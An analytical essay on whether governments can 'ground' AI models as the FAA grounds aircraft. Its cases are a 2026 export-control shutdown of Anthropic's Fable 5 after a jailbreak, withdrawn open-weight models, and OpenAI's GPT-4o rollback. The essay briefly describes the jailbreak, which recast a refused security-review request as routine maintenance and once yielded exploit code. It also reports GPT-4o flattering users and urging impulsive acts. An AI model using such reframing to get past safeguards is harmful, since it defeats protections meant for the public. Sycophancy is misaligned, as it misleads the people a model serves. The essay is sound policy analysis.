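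Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, allowed 90 minutes to take both models down, and gave no details of the threat. David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier run the White House's AI policy, gave the administration's case on X the next day. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports him as saying that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

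The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the rule also covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residency, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not require a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately and violations could bring criminal and civil penalties, the company cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

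Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model gone for everyone and knew that an order about foreigners would achieve it. This is plausible because, by Sacks's account, the administration had first asked for a fix or a complete withdrawal. No law plainly allowed it to demand either, but it did have export controls.

### Export control as a substitute for a grounding power

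The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It had never used one to restrict access to an AI model.

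Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, set out in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain. Lutnick wrote that there was a risk of such services obtaining the two models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

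The order fits that regulation poorly, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries and the order covered foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it, since a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. Commerce itself held in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

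Lawyers disagree about how serious these problems are. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible on its face, partly because export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might be such information. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) presents the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model with both civilian and military uses is exactly what they exist to govern. On 23 June a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.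 The government lifted the order a week later.

### How serious the jailbreak was

The best independent description of Amazon's report is in Katie Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic privately showed the report to Moussouris, a security specialist who has served on a Commerce Department advisory committee. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems, but agreed to do the work when the researchers presented it as ordinary maintenance. The researchers then turned the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris considers all of this routine defensive work. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case the model had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit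 a flaw.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the behaviour in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new.

The tests are limited because Anthropic ran them itself, with a great deal of money at stake, and because they covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained from the model. A jailbreak may open more than its discoverers try. The administration made a larger claim. Sacks described the bypass as making a cyberweapon operable, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that it opened the full hacking abilities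 of Mythos 5. The government has not published evidence for this, and Moussouris's description does not support it. The security specialists led by Alex Stamos took Anthropic's side in an open letter, but their support adds less than their number suggests because, by Moussouris's account, the colleagues who signed had not yet read the report.

Another allegation rests on a single unnamed source. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not identify the group or establish how it got access. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak with the company.

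Anthropic's main objection was to the standard the government had applied. The company wrote that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model. The argument is strong because researchers know of no safeguard that resists all jailbreaks. If any jailbreak justifies a withdrawal, the government cannot use the standard to distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones.

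The administration had a reasonable reply, though it concerned the company more than the model. For two months Anthropic had said publicly that a model with these abilities was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. When somebody got past the safeguards, Sacks wrote, the company put its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But the strength of this reply depends on how severe the jailbreak was. Ball calls that a technical judgment, and thinks officials made it with little time, little technical context and a prejudice against the company.

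The prejudice against Anthropic predated the order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that export limits on frontier models may sometimes be justified, said in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but without published reasons, outsiders had no good way to rule that out.

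### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. But two days later, Politico reported that a deal was in preparation.

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give it to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. This order makes sense if the danger came from the people who might use the model, because the government could vet a hundred organisations but not the whole public. It would be strange if the government had thought the model itself was defective,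 as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier for Fable 5 to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the less capable Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they found both extraordinarily strong. Lutnick publicly confirmed that the government had analysed and approved Fable 5, but the description of CAISI's findings is Anthropic's.

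If CAISI did think that highly of the old safeguards, the purpose of the order is unclear. The fix is also odd, because Anthropic maintained throughout that the reported technique led only to routine defensive work, and then trained a classifier to block that work. Moussouris had warned that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. The new classifier partly supports her warning, since it also hinders some programmers who are doing nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email example raises the same problem.

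Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily other people could get the technique.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

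### The shutdown as a grounding

Officials must have reached some finding, but they kept it secret. According to Digital Today, the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's results before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler pointed to CAISI when asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. The FAA published its grounds for the MAX order before it knew what had caused the crashes, so the government could have stated its reasons in the Fable case without being certain of them.

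The letter's scope was clear on paper, since it named two products and did not cover Anthropic's older models, but its basis was less clear. An official told Axios that other companies' models fell short of the level Mythos had set. Ball recalls, however, that Sacks had that spring called GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. The two statements are compatible, because Sacks was referring to the earlier Mythos Preview. Still, nobody outside the government could check where the line for AI models lay, unlike with the 737s, where anyone could confirm which planes had MCAS.

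The order itself worked better than any other step. Less than five hours after the letter arrived, hundreds of millions of people could no longer use Fable 5. One government cut off the model in every country without consulting the others, whereas grounding the MAX worldwide took many national authorities. Foreign politicians noticed, including the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who observed that when others control your infrastructure, they can unplug it.

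The order lacked most of the protections of an aviation order. It was private until reporters obtained copies, and according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it had no end date and stayed in force until the bureau sent another letter. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the only published test, military-intelligence risk, was vague. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recommends public criteria, an appeals process, a written finding of broad and continuing harm, and automatic expiry after thirty days. The order lasted only eighteen days, so the expiry rule would not have affected it, but a written finding might have made a large difference because Anthropic could have contested it.

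Anthropic supplied a correction far faster than Boeing did, but officials had given different accounts of what needed correcting. Sacks wanted Anthropic to patch one jailbreak. Another official said the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own systems, which Anthropic could not achieve by changing Fable 5. According to press reports cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can currently build. The new classifier met only Sacks's demand.

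Like an aircraft's return to service, the models' return came in stages, the first for vetted users, and followed government testing. But the conditions were of a different kind. When the FAA cleared the MAX, it published the unsafe condition and the work needed to correct it on each aircraft. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, recorded promises about Anthropic's conduct. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to consider reimposing the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, so the government could take both models offline again without finding a new fault in either.

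## Whether an order can reach every copy and every substitute

Officials took Fable 5 offline with one letter to one company, without having to inspect any copies. Grounding aircraft usually takes more work. Airlines know where each of their aircraft is, but mechanics may have to open up every one. Copies of an AI model cost almost nothing to make, and there is no physical fleet to inspect. This difference makes it easier to apply a finding about one copy to all the others, but it can make it much harder for an order to reach them.

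### Why mechanics inspect each aircraft

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a two-month-old Boeing 737-9, a version of the MAX, about six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where the seating layout does not require an emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, traced the cause to Boeing's factory. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), workers had opened the plug to allow repairs to nearby rivets and had closed it without the four bolts that stop it from sliding upward. Nobody had filed the record that would have triggered an inspection. The plug then moved up by fractions of an inch over many flights, too little for a routine preflight check to detect,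 until it came free. Eight people had minor injuries.

The next day the FAA grounded 737-9s with door plugs until their operators had inspected them. The order affected about 171 of the 218 aircraft of that version that Boeing had delivered, The Air Current reported. The FAA at first expected each inspection to take four to eight hours (*Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, 2024). On 12 January it refused to approve Boeing's instructions until it had data from 40 aircraft (*For the Safety of American Travelers*, 2024). The process that the FAA (2024) approved on 24 January covered the bolts, the guide tracks and dozens of associated parts, and AVweb reported that it would take 12 to 24 hours per aircraft. At that rate, inspecting all 171 aircraft would take about 2,000 to 4,000 hours.

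DW's *United finds loose bolts on plane panels in 737 Max probe* (2024) reported that United Airlines had found bolts that needed tightening, and Fortune (2024) reported that Alaska's chief executive had described loose bolts on "many" aircraft. The NTSB later said that every inspected aircraft had its plugs properly seated and all the securing bolts installed. The reports are compatible, since a bolt can be loose without being missing. But as far as anyone knows, only one aircraft had the fault that caused the accident.

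The FAA regarded the design of the plug as safe. Mechanics spent those hours checking whether each aircraft conformed to it, and they had to examine each one to find out. A copy of an AI model's weights is either identical to the original or a different file, and anyone who holds it can check by computing a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. If testers find a dangerous tendency in one copy, all identical copies have it too, so an authority loses nothing at this step by being unable to inspect every copy.

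### What counts as the same model

Even in aviation, regulators do not always ground every aircraft that has the same part. The 737-900ER, an older version, had door plugs identical to those on the 737-9, but the FAA did not ground it. Instead, the agency issued a safety alert that encouraged operators to look at the bolts. This lighter treatment was reasonable because the older aircraft had a different maintenance history. According to the NTSB, every 737-900ER in service had flown long enough that its plugs had been opened and inspected at least once during routine maintenance.

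An authority that wanted to ground an AI model would have to make a similar distinction, because the weights are only one part of what people use. The jailbreak of Fable 5 was no reason to think anything was wrong with Mythos 5, which had the same weights but fewer safeguards by design. If testers had instead found that the underlying model sometimes inserted hidden flaws into the code it wrote, the fault would have affected both products, and a filter against hacking requests would not have fixed it.

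The tools and instructions around a model matter in the same way. A company might use a model as an agent that runs programs on its servers, while a parcel service uses identical weights to answer questions about deliveries. If the model tends to delete files without permission, that is a serious problem for the company but not for the parcel service, whose version cannot access files. What counts as "the same type" therefore has to depend on the fault. If the fault is in a filter, the type is the product with that filter, and if it is in the weights, the type is every product that uses them, except those whose design keeps the fault from doing harm.

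People who download open-weight models also alter them, which makes it harder to define what an order covers. They compress the weights to run on cheaper machines, or train them further for a particular task. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, posted by the Hugging Face user cstr, offers seven converted files of Microsoft's speech model VibeVoice, ranging from 17.4 gigabytes down to 4.7. All of them can turn speech into text. The smallest has lost too much detail to generate good speech, but the next sizes up still can. An order meant to prevent faked voices would miss the compressed versions if it covered only exact copies of Microsoft's file, because their checksums differ. If it covered everything derived from that file, it would also forbid the smallest version, which barely has the dangerous ability.

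A popular model can have a great many descendants. Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open-weight models, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The two counts may measure different things, but no aviation regulator has to work with fleet estimates that differ by a factor of two. Hugging Face also found that people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, more than 3,000 new derivatives would appear during an order that lasted 18 days, as the one against Fable 5 did.

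Aviation law offers a partial solution, since altering a part does not by itself exempt an aircraft from a directive. An order against a model could cover all derivatives by default and exempt any whose maintainer showed that the fault was gone. A company with a product to protect would probably run the tests and apply for an exemption, but a hobbyist who had published a variant two years earlier and forgotten about it would not. The rule would therefore work best on the maintainers who were already easiest to reach.

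### Who would receive the order

The FAA's reach over the 737-9 was nearly complete. By the end of January 2024, operators had inspected all but four of the 171 aircraft. Two of the four were in heavy maintenance and passed inspection by mid-February, and a third, the accident aircraft, was waiting for a new plug. The fourth was fitted out for executives, and American and European sanctions prevented anyone from contacting its operator. The NTSB never learned whether anybody had inspected it, but investigators knew it was the only aircraft unaccounted for.

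For a served model, an order can do at least as well. The recipients are the provider and the few cloud companies that sell access to the model. When the Fable 5 order ended, Anthropic said it would restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. These companies are easy to identify and contact, and they have contracts with one another. In *Deployment corrections*, a plan for responding to dangerous models after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) confine their proposals to models of this kind because they consider such restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source ones.

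An authority can order the developer of an open-weight model to stop distributing it, but that order does not reach people who already have copies. Hugging Face had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). Google's models had 418 million downloads there in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million, Fortune reported in August. These figures do not measure how many copies are in use, because one person may download a model many times, and another may download it once and share it with a hundred others. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the popularity of open models, relies mainly on such public counts of downloads and derivatives. The counts are good evidence of which models developers prefer, but they do not identify the people an authority would need to order to stop using a model.

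An order to the hosting site is more promising. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of repositories, the pages from which people download models, account for 99.2% of downloads. An authority could prevent most new downloads of a model from the site by having it remove the model's most popular pages. Determined users could still look elsewhere, and existing copies would keep running.

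### What became of withdrawn models

Developers have withdrawn open-weight models several times without a government order. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released one called WizardLM 2, a language model. They deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. That was faster than any regulator could have acted, but several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub. The hosting company Novita AI has since offered the largest version to paying customers under its original name.

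The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, from Hugging Face in August 2024, about two years after its release. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Stanford researchers had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. One of them, David Thiel, wanted distributors to withdraw models that could still produce images of child abuse. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, so it is uncertain whether safety was the reason.

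Either way, the model remained easy to find. On Hugging Face's forum, aki0327 asked for help in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* because Runway's page had vanished, and another user replied with the address of a repository that held the same content. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, by ZXC172, offers another copy and describes it as an archive. Both aki0327 and ZXC172 seem to have treated the missing page as an inconvenience, and neither appears to have been trying to evade a safety measure.

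Microsoft released its speech generator, VibeVoice, on 25 August 2025 and removed the code 11 days later. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) says the company did so after discovering that people were using the tool in ways it had not intended. *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, lists the larger version's weights as disabled but still links to the weights of a smaller version. The larger version is still available in other people's repositories. One of cstr's pages, which hosts converted files of it, recorded 1,890 downloads in a month.

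Microsoft would have had trouble getting these copies removed, because it had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute it. Whoever uploaded another copy, *VibeVoice 7B*, cites the licence to defend the upload and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a copyright complaint. The same licence covers Mage-Flow, a Microsoft image model that disappeared from Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. M-vdBerg, who had downloaded the model around 30 July, put an identical copy online. On the copy's page, *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg gives no reason for the original's removal, which may have been routine, and offers to take the copy down if a rights holder asks. M-vdBerg also warns that the copy comes with no safety review or support, so anyone who finds a fault in it has nobody to report it to who could fix it.

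Sometimes a company closes one route to a model and deliberately leaves others open. In November 2025 Google removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Gemma had invented a criminal allegation against Senator Marsha Blackburn and links to nonexistent news articles. Google said it had never meant people outside software development to ask Gemma factual questions there, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*. In *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), the senator's office objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, which were still running. The senator demanded that Google shut its models down completely. Google could have shut down the models running on its own servers, but not the copies of Gemma on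 other people's machines.

Deleting a model from one host also doesn't remove copies that users have moved to another. In 2025, 404 Media found that Hugging Face held models of real people that users had moved there from Civitai, which researchers found people used mainly for pornography. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, and somebody had published a program that transferred models to Hugging Face in batches.

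Because all of these withdrawals were voluntary, nobody broke the law merely by keeping a copy of WizardLM 2 or Mage-Flow. Under a legal order with penalties, Novita AI would presumably stop selling a forbidden model, Hugging Face would remove it, and M-vdBerg would take the copy down. But the order would give authorities no way to find someone who kept the file on a private computer and said nothing about it.

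### Chips as something to count

A model does nothing until a computer runs it, so an authority that cannot count copies could perhaps count the machines. The most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips, which sit in data centres that use a great deal of electricity and belong to known companies. O'Brien and colleagues also treat computing power as a complementary point for overseeing deployed models.

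How much hardware a model needs depends mostly on its size. VibeVoice's larger version has about 9.3 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up 17.4 gigabytes. The compressed file that cstr recommends is 5.8 gigabytes and runs in about 7 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. Mage-Flow needs 18 to 20 gigabytes, which a single expensive graphics card can supply. By the same arithmetic, a model with a trillion parameters would need roughly 2,000 gigabytes at full precision, or more than 600 if compressed as heavily as VibeVoice, and few people own a machine with that much memory.

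Restricting chips is therefore a useful way to control very large models, but not smaller ones. The AI Wire reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face since it began. Most of these models are probably harmless, but a small model can still be dangerous in a narrow way, as the misuse of VibeVoice suggests, and an order to a data centre would not affect it.

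Even for large models, an order to cloud companies would reach some users much more easily than others. A cloud company that sells access to a particular model knows it is doing so and can stop. The same is true of a host like Novita AI, and an official could find such companies by reading their price lists. The order would be much harder to enforce when a customer rents bare machines and loads its own software. The cloud company knows who the customer is and how many chips it has rented, but not necessarily what the customer is running on them. It could search the customer's storage for a file with a forbidden checksum, if its contracts and the law allowed this, but the search would miss weights that had been compressed or encrypted. A more thorough search would intrude on every other customer, most of whom would be doing something unrelated.

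A cloud company could help more once someone else had identified the offender. If investigators traced a series of attacks to a rented server, the company could switch it off within minutes. An order could also require cloud companies to verify who their largest customers are, so that investigators had a name. Neither measure would apply to people who owned their own chips, or to data centres in countries that did not recognise the order.

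A register of chips would also differ from a register of aircraft because an aircraft's type is fixed, while a chip can run a forbidden model in the morning and a permitted one in the afternoon. An authority could use the chip register to see who was able to run a large model. That would narrow the search for copies of an open-weight model, but the register would not list the copies.

### What people use instead

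Even if an order reached every copy of an AI model, its benefit would depend on what people used instead. Grounding the 737-9 protected passengers from its door plugs, but an attacker who loses access to one AI model may switch to another. Withdrawing the first model then prevents only the extra risk it posed compared with the second.

A simple formula covers both situations. Let *p* be the chance that one use of the withdrawn model leads to harm, *q* the chance for the best substitute, and *s* the share of users who switch to that substitute. If those who don't switch cause or suffer no harm, the order removes this share of the total:

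share of harm removed = 1 − *s* × (*q* ÷ *p*)

The order removes nearly all the harm if the substitute is much safer, making *q* small compared with *p*, but none of it if the substitute is just as dangerous and everyone switches.

Suppose a model harms its own users by mistake. In this invented example, a million people ask it each week how much of a medicine to take, and a fault makes it give a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 cases, or 100 times a week. After the withdrawal, 800,000 of these people ask a different model, which makes such an error once in 100,000 cases. They receive 8 dangerous answers a week, so the order has removed 92% of the harm. The reduction would be smaller if some of the other 200,000 guessed at the dose, and much smaller if the second model were a derivative of the first and had inherited the fault. In that case, 80 of the 100 dangerous answers would remain,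 which is a good reason for such an order to cover derivatives.

The Gemma episode fits this pattern, although the person it harmed was not a user. According to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent an allegation when given the same question. One question cannot establish an error rate. But people who ask factual questions generally want true answers, so if Gemini is more accurate, switching them to it protects both them and the people they ask about. The aviation logic holds as long as the person using the model does not want the harmful result.

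Users' own interest in avoiding harm also makes open-weight models less of a problem. Alaska Airlines grounded its 737-9s immediately after the accident, a day before the FAA required inspections. It also inspected the plugs on all its 737-900ERs, though the FAA had only encouraged operators to do so. A second accident would have been a catastrophe for the airline as well as its passengers. A hospital that runs a downloaded model has a similar reason to stop once it learns that the model gets doses wrong. If an authority did not know the hospital had the model, it could not send an order, but it could still publish a warning and expect many users to act on it.

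A warning won't stop someone who wants to cause harm. Suppose 100 criminals each try one real attack and succeed as often as the models did in the simulation Krikorian cites, 30% of the time with Mythos Preview and 20% with GPT-5.5. With Mythos Preview, 30 succeed. If an authority withdraws it and all the criminals switch to GPT-5.5, 20 succeed, so the order prevents a third of the successful attacks. If a fifth give up instead of switching, 16 succeed, and the order prevents nearly half.

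The order helps much less if attackers can keep trying. If each criminal can make ten independent attempts, about 97 of the 100 succeed at least once with Mythos Preview and about 89 with GPT-5.5, so the order protects only about 8% of the victims. Real defenders would notice some of the failed attempts and respond, which would help, but an attacker who can easily retry loses little by using a slightly weaker model.

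These results depend on success rates that are very uncertain. If the two models were equally capable, the order would prevent only the attacks of those who gave up. If GPT-5.5's true rate were 5%, the order would prevent 25 of the 30 single-attempt attacks. An authority that wants to justify a withdrawal on grounds of misuse therefore needs to test the substitutes as carefully as the model itself.

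Withdrawing two products built on the same underlying model can affect criminals very differently, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. If that is true, criminals with access to it would lose a lot from its withdrawal. They would have lost almost nothing from the withdrawal of Fable 5, unless the jailbreak unlocked behaviour that weaker models could not match.

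For an open-weight model, the best substitute is another copy of the same model. Then *q* equals *p*, and an order probably prevents some harm, but only from people who give up looking for a copy. A professional fraudster would search for a converted copy of VibeVoice and install the software to run it, but someone who wanted to fake a relative's voice on a whim might not bother.

Marginal risk can also mislead an authority that applies it to one model at a time. Suppose five companies each serve a model that is equally good at planning attacks, and nobody else has one. Withdrawing only one would achieve nothing, because its users could move to the other four, so each company could truthfully say that its own model adds no risk. Yet withdrawing all five would remove the danger. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks gives a jailbreak a low score on its first criterion when widely available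 tools, including weaker models, can do what the jailbreak makes possible. That criterion is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but using it to decide withdrawals would let the danger grow in small steps, as long as each new model was only slightly more dangerous than those already available.

In such a case, an authority would have to order the withdrawal of every served model that had the ability, rather than name a particular model. A directive about a faulty engine similarly covers every aircraft that carries it. But mechanics can identify an engine by its model number, whereas testers would have to measure the ability in each AI model, and rival companies would dispute the results. The order would also stop working once an open-weight model reached the same level, because withdrawing served models would then deny attackers only what those models did better than the open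 one.

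## What instant fixes change

The provider of a served model can change it for every user at once, but an aircraft manufacturer cannot do this with its fleet. This gives sceptics another argument against a grounding power. Regulators ground aircraft because repairs take time and passengers should not fly in the meantime. If a provider can replace a faulty model immediately, nobody has to lose the service, and an official order would only delay the repair.

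The strongest form of this argument covers only faults that meet three conditions. Somebody knows the cause, the provider is willing to act, and a safe version, either corrected or earlier, is available to install. When all three hold, a rollback is better than a withdrawal because users keep the service.

A formula helps to show how much a fast repair achieves:

exposure = people affected per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to deploy)

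The days to detect run from the release of the faulty version until someone who can act recognises the fault. The days to decide end when that person orders a remedy, and the days to deploy end when the last user has it. The result, in person-days, measures how many people encountered the faulty version and for how long, not how many it harmed.

Instant deployment shrinks only the last term, and not to zero if engineers must first write and test a correction. It can also raise the number of people affected per day, because a faulty update spreads as quickly as a repair. Almost two years after airlines began flying the 737 MAX, the worldwide fleet had reached 387 aircraft, whereas OpenAI once sent a faulty update to ChatGPT's users in two days.

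### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI released that update to its GPT-4o model over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. In a 29 April post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said free users had the old version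 back and paid users would follow.

Counting from the end of the release, OpenAI took two days to detect the fault, at most one to decide what to do and about one to deploy the fix. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even if each person used it on only one day a week, it had an average of 71 million users a day. If they all got the updated model, total exposure over the four days was at least 285 million person-days. An instant rollback would have cut that by about a quarter. The harm was surely much smaller than the exposure, since most people probably received nothing worse than an undeserved compliment, and the new system prompt reduced the flattery during the last day or two.

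OpenAI could have avoided all of it by heeding some of its expert testers, who said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The user trial was a poor substitute, because people may well approve of a model that flatters them. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

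This case was close to ideal for a quick repair. OpenAI knew which update had caused the fault, wanted to remove it and had an earlier version ready. The fault was also obvious enough that people noticed it within days. If a model made a dangerous error once in 10,000 answers, it could take much longer for anyone to see a pattern.

For Fable 5, by contrast, how quickly Anthropic could install its new classifier made little difference, because users waited 18 days while the company trained it and the government tested it.

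### Six thousand Airbus jets

Airlines can roll back software too. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancun to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The Airbus A320 lost about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

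Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that it had concluded intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls needed. It suspected the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch, and concluded that only one version of the computer's software, L104, had the weakness. In its *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), Airbus told airlines to go back to an earlier version, L103+, before each affected aircraft's next flight.

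European regulators made the instruction compulsory the same day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) took effect just before midnight on 29 November. After that, an affected aircraft could fly only to reach a place where mechanics could fix it, without passengers and in at most three flights. The FAA issued a matching directive. As ch-aviation (2025) pointed out, A320s without the faulty configuration kept flying, so the directives grounded unrepaired aircraft rather than the whole type.

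Airbus estimated three hours of labour per aircraft. On many jets, a mechanic could upload the old software by cable from a portable data loader, but others needed different computers. According to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, about 6,000 jets were affected, of which two-thirds needed only a brief return to earlier software and more than 1,000 might need new hardware. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of 2,007 aircraft might need work, at a labour cost of $255 each.

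The work went faster than airlines had feared, despite practical problems. According to ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* (2025), Airbus did not know in real time which software each jet was running, and at least one major airline had too few data loaders. American Airlines first thought 340 of its aircraft needed the fix, then cut the figure to 209. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 jets worldwide were still waiting for the fix by 1 December. Either fewer hardware replacements were needed than first estimated, or mechanics made them unusually quickly.

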